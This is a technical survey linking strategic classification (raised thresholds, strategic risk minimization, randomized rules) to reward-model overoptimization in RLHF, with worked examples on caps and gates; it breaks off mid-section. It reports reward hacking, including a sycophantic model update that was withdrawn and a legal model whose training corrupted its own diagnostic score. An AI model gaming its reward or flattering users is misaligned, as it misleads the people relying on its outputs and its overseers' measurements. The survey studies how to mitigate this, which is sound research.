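# Strategy-robust classifier design and its counterparts in reward models: ensembles, weight averaging, uncertainty penalties and adversarial training

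## Gaming a classifier and gaming a reward model

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects know the rule and spend effort or money changing their features to be accepted. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit accounts to raise a credit score, or a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through. A rule that was accurate on past data can fail badly once people adapt to it, so researchers look for rules that will still be accurate after people adapt.

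Developers of language models face a similar problem. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, fit a reward model that scores any response, and then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, enough optimization for it leads to responses that score well without being good.

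### The classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a school that uses the number of books in a child's home as an admissions criterion. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the criterion can buy books that nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that keeping the rule secret does not solve the problem, because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes insist on publication.

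Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Each point x in a population has a true label h(x), which is +1 or −1. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant starts at x, may move to another point y at a cost c(x, y), and receives f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) raises f by 2, so a rejected Contestant moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. The point Contestant chooses is the best response, written Δ(x). Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), meaning that the classification of the altered features matches the true label of the original ones.

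As an example with invented numbers, suppose the school accepts households with at least 100 books, and that this threshold correctly separates strong students from weak ones. Each extra book costs a family 0.05, in units where acceptance is worth 2. A family with 70 books would spend 1.5 on the missing 30, so it buys them. A family with 50 would have to spend 2.5, which is more than acceptance is worth, so it does not. The school therefore wrongly admits every household that started with 61 to 99 books, although its rule fitted the original data perfectly.

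Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other sees that commitment before responding. Moving first is an advantage because Jury can work out the response to each possible rule and pick the rule that does best after the response. When the cost of a move is the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, as with books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. In effect, the algorithm moves the cutoff to allow for gaming. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even a close approximation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

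Later work generalized the model of the subject. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, writes the subject's utility as value minus cost, where the value may be a fixed prize for passing or the score itself. The standard model assumes that subjects know the whole rule, which Podimata considers useful for worst-case analysis but far from realistic. It also assumes that the designer knows what subjects value and what their moves cost, and that changing the features does not change a subject's true label.

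Under that last assumption, every change of features counts as gaming, but the assumption is often false. A student who switches schools to get a better class rank has gamed the admissions rule, while one who studies harder has become a better candidate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) formally defines this distinction in causal terms and proves that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. The distinction matters a great deal for language models, because the purpose of training them is to improve their responses.

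### From comparisons to a score

Most later work follows the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. The team first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations of good behavior. The resulting model is called the reference policy, where "policy" is the usual word for a language model that produces responses. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contain plenty of honest disagreement.

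To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in compact form. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The training loss is the average, over all pairs, of

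−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ),

and it falls as the reward model puts the preferred response further ahead.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the score. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. A reward model has no acceptance threshold like a school's, which complicates any talk of raising one. The loss also constrains the scores only on responses like those that labelers compared, most of which came from the reference policy or something close to it. The score of an out-of-distribution response, one unlike anything in the comparison data, is an extrapolation.

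### Two ways to optimize against the score

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy in many small steps so that its responses score higher. Left to itself the process would drift wherever the score leads, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the quantity to maximize is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

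The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence, the unit when the logarithm is natural. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

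The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting this expression shows that, for a given prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_best. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two coincide.

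The optimum is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the score, so errors in the score are exponentiated too. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that response's probability relative to other responses is e^(1/β) times what it should be. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training of the policy. One draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Papers commonly report how far this moves the output distribution with the formula

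KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and a single draw can be derived by ranking all possible responses by score, so that each draw amounts to a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. A single draw has density 1, and the largest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u], where E[log u] is −1/n under the second density. It is 0.64 nats for four responses, 5.9 for a thousand and about 8.4 for 12,500. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* therefore recommends best-of-n for small amounts of optimization and reinforcement learning beyond that.

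*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, so that repeats are rare. Long free-form answers plausibly meet this condition even for large n, but one-word answers may well not.

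### Overoptimization and the gold-model experiment

Overoptimization, which many authors call reward hacking, is the stage at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, whereas an overoptimized policy raises its score even on new prompts, and the fault is in what the score measures.

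*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found early evidence of this effect in human judgments. It trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The effect reached a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to validate almost anything users told it. According to Lambert's summary of the company's postmortem, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the primary rewards, while offline benchmarks looked good and A/B testers preferred the new version. *Better Call Reward* (2026)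 documents a smaller case, in which a legal model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to an answer. Training also corrupted the diagnostic score meant to catch the failure.

Cases like these show that overoptimization happens, but measuring how it grows, or whether a remedy reduces it, takes far more human judgments than most laboratories can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold reward was always labeled as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons. They held out a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion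 parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the output with both the proxy and the gold model. The optimizer never had access to the gold reward, so the gap between the two scores shows how much of the apparent progress was false.

In both kinds of optimization the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, flattened and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and two constants a and b fitted to each setting, the gold reward followed

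- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a measures how fast optimization helps at first, and b measures how strongly it later hurts. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it as a prediction in an experiment with n up to 60,000.

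Larger proxies had smaller values of b. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, no proxy did much better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The finding most relevant to remedies is that the KL penalty acted like early stopping in these experiments. It kept the policy closer to the reference, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

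They explain the fall by separating two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward also selects partly for noise. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average. Such noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but it cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of present-day systems, in which strong optimization pushes a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered.

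The pattern is less regular on a single prompt. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold reward than the sponge. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward is itself a model's estimate.

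The design nonetheless became the template for testing remedies, since anyone with a few reward models can use it to plot both curves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe their setup as the one Gao and colleagues used, except that they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. They also used openly available models, including a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and stopped best-of-n at 12,500 samples because of the computation required.

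### How far the two problems match

Both literatures start from Goodhart's law but have developed largely separately. Gao and colleagues, for example, relate their work to adversarial robustness and earlier theories of reward hacking but do not cite strategic classification. The explicit link is recent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes RLHF as a Stackelberg game in which the designer of the reward model leads and the policy optimizer follows, with the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective as its best response. On this reading, reward hacking is the follower's response to a badly specified reward model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses the same order of play and concludes that the leader, anticipating this response, may do better by providing a reward model other than the one that best describes the user's preferences.

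| | Strategic classification | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| The designer commits to | a published classifier | a reward model and a penalty β |
| The follower starts from | its true features | the reference policy |
| The follower gains | acceptance, or a higher score | a higher proxy reward |
| A move costs | what the new features cost | β times the KL divergence |
| The designer is judged on | accuracy after the response | the true quality of the responses |

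The order of play can be disputed. Two other works from 2026, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe an earlier formulation by Makar-Limanov and colleagues in which the language model moves first and the reward model follows. That order makes sense when developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output. When the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, as in the gold-model experiments, the designer moves first.

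The two settings also differ in ways the table doesn't show. A classifier's designer can't set the price of a family's books, whereas a reward model's designer chooses β and can penalize movement as heavily as she likes. A heavy penalty also limits improvement, however, because a language model at first gets better as it moves away from the reference policy. In the standard model of strategic classification, the designer loses nothing by preventing every move. Contestant also studies the rule and plans around it, while best-of-n sampling only selects among outputs. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

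The most consequential difference is what the designer knows. The school in the example knows which households deserve a place and what a book costs, and it can compute exactly which households will buy books to get in. A reward model's designer can use the formula above to predict the form of the best response, but she does not know which responses the reward model overrates; if she did, she would correct the scores.

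The classification literature offers two main prescriptions. One is to set the cutoff above the true one by the distance that gaming can move a subject. The other is to fit the rule to the inputs that will arrive after subjects have responded to it. Podimata describes a version called strategic empirical risk minimization, which includes subjects' best response in the training objective. The nearest counterparts in reward modeling are a reward set deliberately below the best estimate wherever the model may be wrong, and a reward model trained on the responses that optimization against it produces. These pairings rest on a similarity between the two games, and the experimenters who built conservative and robust reward models mostly did not have classifiers in mind. Both prescriptions assume a designer who knows how hard gaming is and whom it benefits. The remaining question is which of them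 can be adapted for a designer who has to estimate where her own rule is wrong.

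## Raised thresholds in the spam experiment of Hardt and colleagues

A designer who expects gaming can raise the threshold, fit the rule to the responses it will provoke, or leave part of the decision to chance. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find how far to raise the threshold and tested their method on spam reviews. In their model, a subject changes its features only if the change costs less than 2, the value of acceptance.

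### Moving a cutoff from 60 to 70

Suppose an employer wants to hire the candidates who would score above 60 on a test without coaching. Coaching adds points but no ability. Each point costs 0.2 and a candidate will pay up to 2 in total, so nobody buys more than 10 points. If the cutoff is 60, everyone who started above 50 gets in. If the cutoff is 70, a candidate at 59 would have to pay 2.2 and doesn't, while a candidate at 65 pays 1 and passes, so the employer hires all the candidates it wants and no others.

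Candidates between 60 and 70 were good enough all along, but now they must buy coaching to be hired. The employer also has to know the price of coaching. Suppose some candidates pay only 0.1 a point. Then no single cutoff sorts both them and the full-price candidates correctly. With a cutoff of 70, the employer wrongly hires a discounted candidate who starts at 55 and pays 1.5 to reach 70. A cutoff of 80 would keep him out, but it would also shut out every full-price candidate between 60 and 70, because they cannot profitably buy more than 10 points.

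### Finding the cutoff when there are many features

Most classifiers use many features, and then it is less obvious what raising the threshold means. The solution of Hardt and colleagues covers separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{ 0, c₂(y) − c₁(x) }.

In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same cost function, as with the school's books, and moving to a state of equal or lower cost is free. A subject is then accepted whenever the lowest-cost accepted state costs less than 2 more than her own. Only that lowest cost affects who passes, so the designer loses nothing by using a rule that accepts every state with a cost of at least s, and she only has to find the threshold s.

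The algorithm takes a sample of labeled examples and uses each one's price plus 2 as a candidate for s. For each candidate, it counts the examples that the rule would misclassify after gaming, when everyone priced above s − 2 passes. It then keeps the candidate with the fewest errors. On the employer's test, it would choose a value near 70. The algorithm runs quickly because it searches for a single number, even when the true classifier belongs to a class that no efficient algorithm can learn.

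Even the best possible accuracy under gaming may be low. If two states are equally hard to reach, a subject can switch between them without effort, so no deterministic rule can separate subjects who start in one from those who start in the other.

The method extends to a cost that is the minimum of k separable costs, but the running time then grows as the sample size to the power k. Every cost on a finite population can be written this way, though k may be enormous. Hardt and colleagues' NP-hardness result for general costs holds even if the designer knows every subject's true label, and even if costs behave like distances. They prove this by encoding a logic puzzle in a population where every move costs either 1.5, which is low enough for a subject to make the move, or 2.5, which is too high. The designer must solve the puzzle to do appreciably better than rejecting everyone.

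### The spam data

The experiment used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of them were labeled as spam. Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues then assigned a cost to changing each feature. Most of the features are technically easy to change, so they based the costs on the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a link from a message defeats the message's purpose, and posting on the page of a low-rated place reaches fewer readers. Seven features, including the numbers of links and phone numbers, cost 1 per unit to decrease. Four, including the number of followers, cost 1 per unit to increase. Another four, such as the number of words or capital letters, cost 0.1 per unit to increase. Hardt and colleagues call these values rather arbitrary.

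For comparison, Hardt and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that takes no account of gaming. They made the new algorithm's assumed costs wrong in two ways, because a test in which spammers followed those costs exactly would have favored it. The true cost included a squared-distance term, which no separable cost can represent, and they added random noise to each feature's cost before giving the costs to the algorithm. They also varied how much the spammers gamed. The algorithm beat the SVM even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were far from the true ones.

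A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed difficulty of changing each feature often did even better. The reasoning was that the SVM's score is itself a fairly reliable feature. At one extreme, the hybrid kept the SVM's weights and moved only its cutoff.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, repeated the experiment with a true cost that mixed the linear one with squared distance.

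| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores gaming, and nobody games | 81% |
| Ignores gaming, and subjects game | about 54% |
| Algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, true cost almost linear | about 69% |
| Same algorithm, true cost further from linear | falls quickly to 50% |
| Trained on anticipated responses, squared distance at least a fifth of the cost | about 80% |

Half the data is spam, so a cutoff raised far too little scores 50% by accepting everything, and one raised far too much scores 50% by rejecting everything. The raised threshold does considerably worse in these results than in the original ones. The strength of gaming may account for part of the difference, since in one of their tests with a wrong cost function, Hardt and colleagues let subjects move only half as far as the theory assumes. The rule in the last row trained on the same cost function that generated the test responses,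 so its 80% reflects knowledge of that function as well as a better method.

### How far to shift when the cost is known, and when it is not

For linear classifiers there is now a simple formula for the shift. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, consider a rule that accepts a subject when a weighted sum of features reaches a cutoff. Raising feature j by one unit costs αⱼ, and lowering a feature brings no refund. If wⱼ is the weight on feature j and v is the value of acceptance, the cutoff should go up by

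v · maxⱼ ( wⱼ / αⱼ ).

The ratio is how many points of score a unit of spending buys, and a subject who games puts all her spending into the feature with the highest ratio. The employer's test has one feature with weight 1, a price of 0.2 and v = 2, which gives the shift of 10. Suppose the employer instead scores a work sample with weight 3 and a questionnaire with weight 1, and a point costs 1 on the work sample and 0.2 on the questionnaire. The ratios are 3 and 5, so the questionnaire determines the shift even though its weight is lower.

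Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the shifted rule accepts the same people after gaming as the original rule accepted before gaming. If the chance of being qualified rises with a weighted sum of the features, the designer can turn the best ordinary linear rule into the best strategic one by moving only its cutoff. In the spam model, the designer had to take the direction of the rule from the cost function, because worsening one feature offset the cost of improving another.

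All this assumes that the designer knows the cost function. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows how badly a designer can do with one that is slightly wrong. For any two cost functions that weigh the features even slightly differently, there is a population on which each cost function has a perfect linear rule, but every rule that is perfect under one does no better than a coin toss under the other. This is a worst-case population, so the theorem does not predict how a small error would affect performance on ordinary data, but it does rule out any guarantee that holds for all data.

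Their remedy is to name a set of plausible costs and minimize the error under the worst of them. If the employer knows only that the cost per point is the same for everyone and is either 0.1 or 0.2, she can set the cutoff at 75. She then wrongly rejects candidates between 60 and 65 if the cost is 0.2, and wrongly hires those between 55 and 60 if it is 0.1. Either way the band of mistakes is 5 points wide, whereas a cutoff of 70 or 80 risks a band of 10. Levanon and Rosenfeld tried this approach on artificial data, with an estimated cost four times the true one. Using the estimate alone gave 74% accuracy, guarding against a range of costs gave 91%, and knowing the true cost gave about 100%. The range has to contain the true cost, and a wider range makes the rule more cautious.

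For a reward model, which has no cutoff to move, the counterparts of a raised threshold are caps and saturating rewards.

### Who pays for a raised threshold

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost a qualified subject must incur to be accepted. With the employer's cutoff at 60, the burden is zero. With the cutoff at 70, the cost is 0.2 for a qualified candidate who starts at 69 and 1.8 for one who starts at 61. If qualified candidates' starting scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, the burden is 0.25.

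Milli and colleagues prove that a designer cannot avoid the trade-off between accuracy and burden when features that indicate better prospects always take more effort to reach. As the threshold rises above the one that would be best without gaming, accuracy improves up to a point and then declines, while the burden never falls. Any rule more accurate than the unraised one therefore imposes a higher burden. They recommend choosing a threshold between the unraised one and the most accurate one, depending on the setting. Where subjects learn to game only gradually, as when romance authors traded tips on Amazon's recommendation algorithm, the designer can also start with a low threshold and raise it over time.

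Raising the threshold may burden some groups more than others. Using 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When they assumed that gaining a point was equally hard for everyone, a higher loan threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. They also proved that a higher threshold widens the gap when two groups have identical scores but one finds it harder to gain each point.

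The burden on subjects is easier to justify if some of the money they spend to meet a raised threshold buys real improvement. When subjects who raise their features also become better qualified, as the original data would predict, Shrivastava and colleagues show that the best cutoff on a single feature lies between the unraised one and the fully raised one. They also prove that a designer who cannot estimate the improvement does at least as well with the best gaming-proof linear rule as with the best ordinary one. This result covers only the best possible rules, which training may not find. On data about law students, a rule trained to resist gaming had an error of 30% once improvement counted, against 5% for an ordinary SVM. A stricter cutoff can itself encourage improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a model in which real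 improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to move a subject further, so a firm that anticipates gaming can set a standard that makes improvement the better choice.

### Training a rule on the responses it provokes

Raising a threshold changes one number. Strategic empirical risk minimization is a more general method that replaces each training example x with the subject's response Δ(x) and chooses the classifier that minimizes error on the altered data. The classifier affects this error both by classifying the altered features and by determining how subjects alter them.

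A designer who considers only the first role can set the cutoff too low. Suppose the employer retrains her cutoff on the scores she receives, and that equally many candidates start at each score. With the cutoff at 62, everyone who started between 52 and 62 arrives with a score of 62. Most of them are unqualified, so the retrained cutoff moves just above 62, and the candidates raise their scores to match. When the cutoff reaches 65, half the candidates at that score are qualified, and she sees no reason in the data to raise it further, so she still hires everyone who started above 55. If she had worked out how candidates would respond to each cutoff, she would have seen that each additional point up to 70 excludes only unqualified candidates.

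Modern classifiers learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters to reduce error, so the designer needs to know how each subject's response changes when the parameters change slightly. Usually the response stays the same, but it jumps when the subject gives up or finds the move worthwhile. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the accept-or-reject outcome with a smooth curve so that the response shifts gradually. They compute the response with an optimization routine that gradients can pass through, and train the whole system end to end. The score must be linear in the features subjects can change, but the rest of the model can be a neural network.

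Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, remove that restriction. They restate the subject's problem as finding the move that crosses the decision boundary at the lowest cost, provided that cost is less than 2. Applying the implicit function theorem to the conditions that this move must satisfy gives the rate at which it changes with the classifier's parameters. Training then follows the total gradient, which includes both the parameters' direct effect on the error and their effect through the subjects' responses.

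They tested small neural networks on nine data sets. The total gradient gave the highest accuracy under gaming on six and tied for the highest on a seventh. On data about bank customers, it reached 85.5%, against 80.8% for training that ignored gaming. Its other gains over that baseline were 3 points or less. On one data set, a version that treated the responses as fixed reached 86.0%, against 64.5% for the total gradient.

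An older method did worse than ignoring gaming on six of the nine. It also treated the responses as fixed and predicted them badly. Against an ordinary linear rule on the bank data, its simulated subjects gamed successfully in 3% of cases, while the method of Geary and colleagues found successful moves for 24%. A rule trained against weak simulated gaming can evidently be worse than one that ignores gaming. The test used both methods to generate the gaming, so accuracy could be lower than reported if subjects found moves that both methods missed. Adversarially trained reward models likewise depend on how well developers can find the responses that fool the models.

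### When a random decision does better

Deciding at random can help a designer, but only when subjects game the classifier. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows this with a population of two types. Half have the feature value 1 and are unqualified, and half have the value 2 and are qualified. A subject gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by moving from 1 to 2. If the designer accepts only subjects at 2, everyone at 1 moves there, and she is right half the time. Her accuracy is the same if she accepts or rejects everyone. If she instead accepts everyone at 2 and tosses a coin for each subject at 1, moving raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5. That gain only offsets the loss from moving, so nobody moves. She is then right about all the qualified subjects and half the unqualified ones, an accuracy of 75%.

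A raised threshold fails here because there is no value above 2 to raise it to. Braverman and Garg identify two conditions under which a random rule on a single feature can be more accurate than any threshold. Either the cutoff can't be raised usefully, because the scale ends or the cost jumps past the required amount, or subjects can move for free between values that the designer needs to tell apart. If the employer's test stopped at 65, no cutoff could work perfectly. The best cutoffs would hire either everyone who started above 55 or nobody, and both would misjudge a band of candidates 5 points wide. If the chance of being hired instead rose steadily from zero at 55 to certainty at 65, coaching would never be worth its price, and with equally many candidates at each score, the employer would make half as many mistakes.

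Random rules also spare qualified subjects the cost of gaming. Suppose the designer wants to maximize accuracy minus this cost. If costs are well behaved, at least one of the best rules is a random rule that gives nobody a reason to change their features. But the designer may find it hard to keep to this rule, because once subjects leave their features unchanged, she sees their true features and would do better to apply the original cutoff. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule more accurate than the best deterministic one gives the designer such an incentive to abandon it. The law may also forbid treating identical applicants differently. Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier instead, which can have a similar effect and is easier to commit to.

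In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) look for a condition, covering any number of features, under which drawing a rule at random for each subject beats the best deterministic rule. They argue that it does if the best deterministic rule still makes errors and if two equally good rules exist with no single pattern of responses that is best against both. Such rules could exist when different features carry the same information, so that a subject would have to fake both sets to be sure of passing. But the proof assumes that a best response always does the designer the most harm. That fails under a raised threshold, where a qualified candidate at 65 has to move to be classified correctly, so the condition is most reliable where only unqualified subjects need to game the rule. Developers use reward-model ensembles in the related hope that a response that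 fools one model will not fool the others.

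## Thresholds, caps and saturating rewards

An employer who raises her cutoff from 60 to 70 gets the same result as she would by keeping it at 60 and subtracting 10 points from every candidate's score. Subtracting the same amount from every reward has no such effect on a policy in training, because the policy faces no cutoff. Training pushes it toward the outputs with the highest reward, and the subtraction doesn't change which outputs those are. A threshold therefore matters only if it changes the shape of the reward.

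### Why subtracting a constant does nothing

The best policy under the KL-regularized objective weights each response by π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) and divides by the sum of the weights. Subtracting c from every reward multiplies each weight and their sum by exp(−c/β). This factor cancels, so the policy doesn't change, even if c differs from prompt to prompt. Best-of-n sampling also returns the same response, because the subtraction doesn't change how the responses rank.

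In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtracted a reference score for each prompt from the reward. The policies trained this way performed no differently from those trained on the raw reward.

A deduction has an effect if it varies between responses to the same prompt. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a formula that deducts more where the reward model is less certain. A developer who wants to apply one rule to all responses has to make the reward a nonlinear function of the score instead. She can use a gate, which gives a fixed reward above some score and nothing below it, or a cap, which stops counting points beyond a ceiling. She can also use a curve that flattens gradually.

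### A gate on the proxy score

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are hacks, meaning they score well without being good, and these have a proxy score of 9. Another 19% are good and score 7, and the remaining 80% are mediocre and score 5. With β = 0.5, each extra point multiplies a response's weight by e², or about 7.4. The best policy for each of several rewards is as follows, with rounded figures.

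| Reward | Hacks | Good | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Raw proxy score | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 1 for a score above 6, otherwise 0 | 3% | 62% | 35% |
| 1 for a score above 8, otherwise 0 | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Proxy score capped at 7 | 5% | 89% | 7% |

Under the raw score, a hack's four-point lead over a mediocre answer multiplies its relative weight by about 3,000. The gate at 6 gives hacks and good answers the same reward, so their ratio stays at the reference policy's one hack for every 19 good answers. Part of the improvement comes from weaker optimization, because the gate's reward is at most 1 while the raw scores span four points. But weaker optimization alone helps less. Dividing the raw score by four, so that it also spans one point, gives 5% hacks and only 37% good answers.

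Raising the threshold to 8 more than doubles the share of hacks, because only hacks now pass. The increase grows with the reward for passing. If that reward is 4 instead of 1, hacks make up 97% of the output with the threshold at 8 and 5% with it at 6. At 6, their share can never exceed 5%, however large the reward, because good answers receive it too.

A bounded reward also gives some protection when the gate is in the wrong place. If every reward lies between 0 and B, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so hacks that start at 1% can't exceed 7.4%. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which responses are hacks. But it restrains rare good answers just as much, and it does little about hacks that are common to begin with.

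### Why a higher gate can admit more hacks

Raising the employer's cutoff works because coaching adds at most 10 points and qualified candidates can also buy coaching to meet the higher cutoff. But raising a reward threshold to 8 rejects a good answer that scores 7, because its score can't rise unless the answer itself changes.

If a developer knew that the proxy never overrated a response by more than two points, she could exclude every bad response by setting the gate two points above the quality she wanted. This gate would be the exact counterpart of the employer's cutoff. But reward models have no such limit on their errors, and a worthless response can get the highest score.

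*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows in a theoretical analysis that overoptimization comes mainly from reward errors on high-reward responses, because the exponential weighting makes these errors count more than those on lower-reward responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. It gives an example in which the reward predicts acceptance well in the training data, but optimizing it lowers the true acceptance rate.

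Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, measured where one reward model stopped being reliable. They converted its scores into predicted probabilities that a policy's response would beat one from the reference policy, and compared these predictions with a separate judge model's verdicts. The two moved together until the prediction passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a score lead of 1.4 points. Beyond that, a higher score did little to predict whether the judge would prefer the response.

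### The original features and the finished response

In strategic classification only a subject's original features count, so the employer has to discount any effect of coaching on a candidate's score. Users of a language model, however, receive the trained policy's response, and what the reference policy would have written doesn't matter to them. In the worked example, a rule that prevented every change would keep hacks at 1% but also leave 80% of the answers mediocre.

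The standard model also assumes that a classifier's designer knows the cost function for gaming. A developer knows only part of the corresponding penalty, the coefficient β that she sets. The rest depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy. Moving all the output to a type of response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p), which is 2.3 points for the hacks in the example and 0.8 for the good answers. Hacks outnumber good answers because they score two points more and their penalty is only 1.5 points larger. If β were above 0.68, the difference in penalties would exceed two points and good answers would outnumber hacks. But to choose β this way, the developer would have to know how common hacks were and how far the proxy overrated them.

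### Log-sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues derive a curved reward from a statement of what training should achieve. They want the policy to produce the responses that the reference policy would produce if one kept only the good ones. With an exponent to control the strength of the change, the target is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · p(good | x, y)^(1/β).

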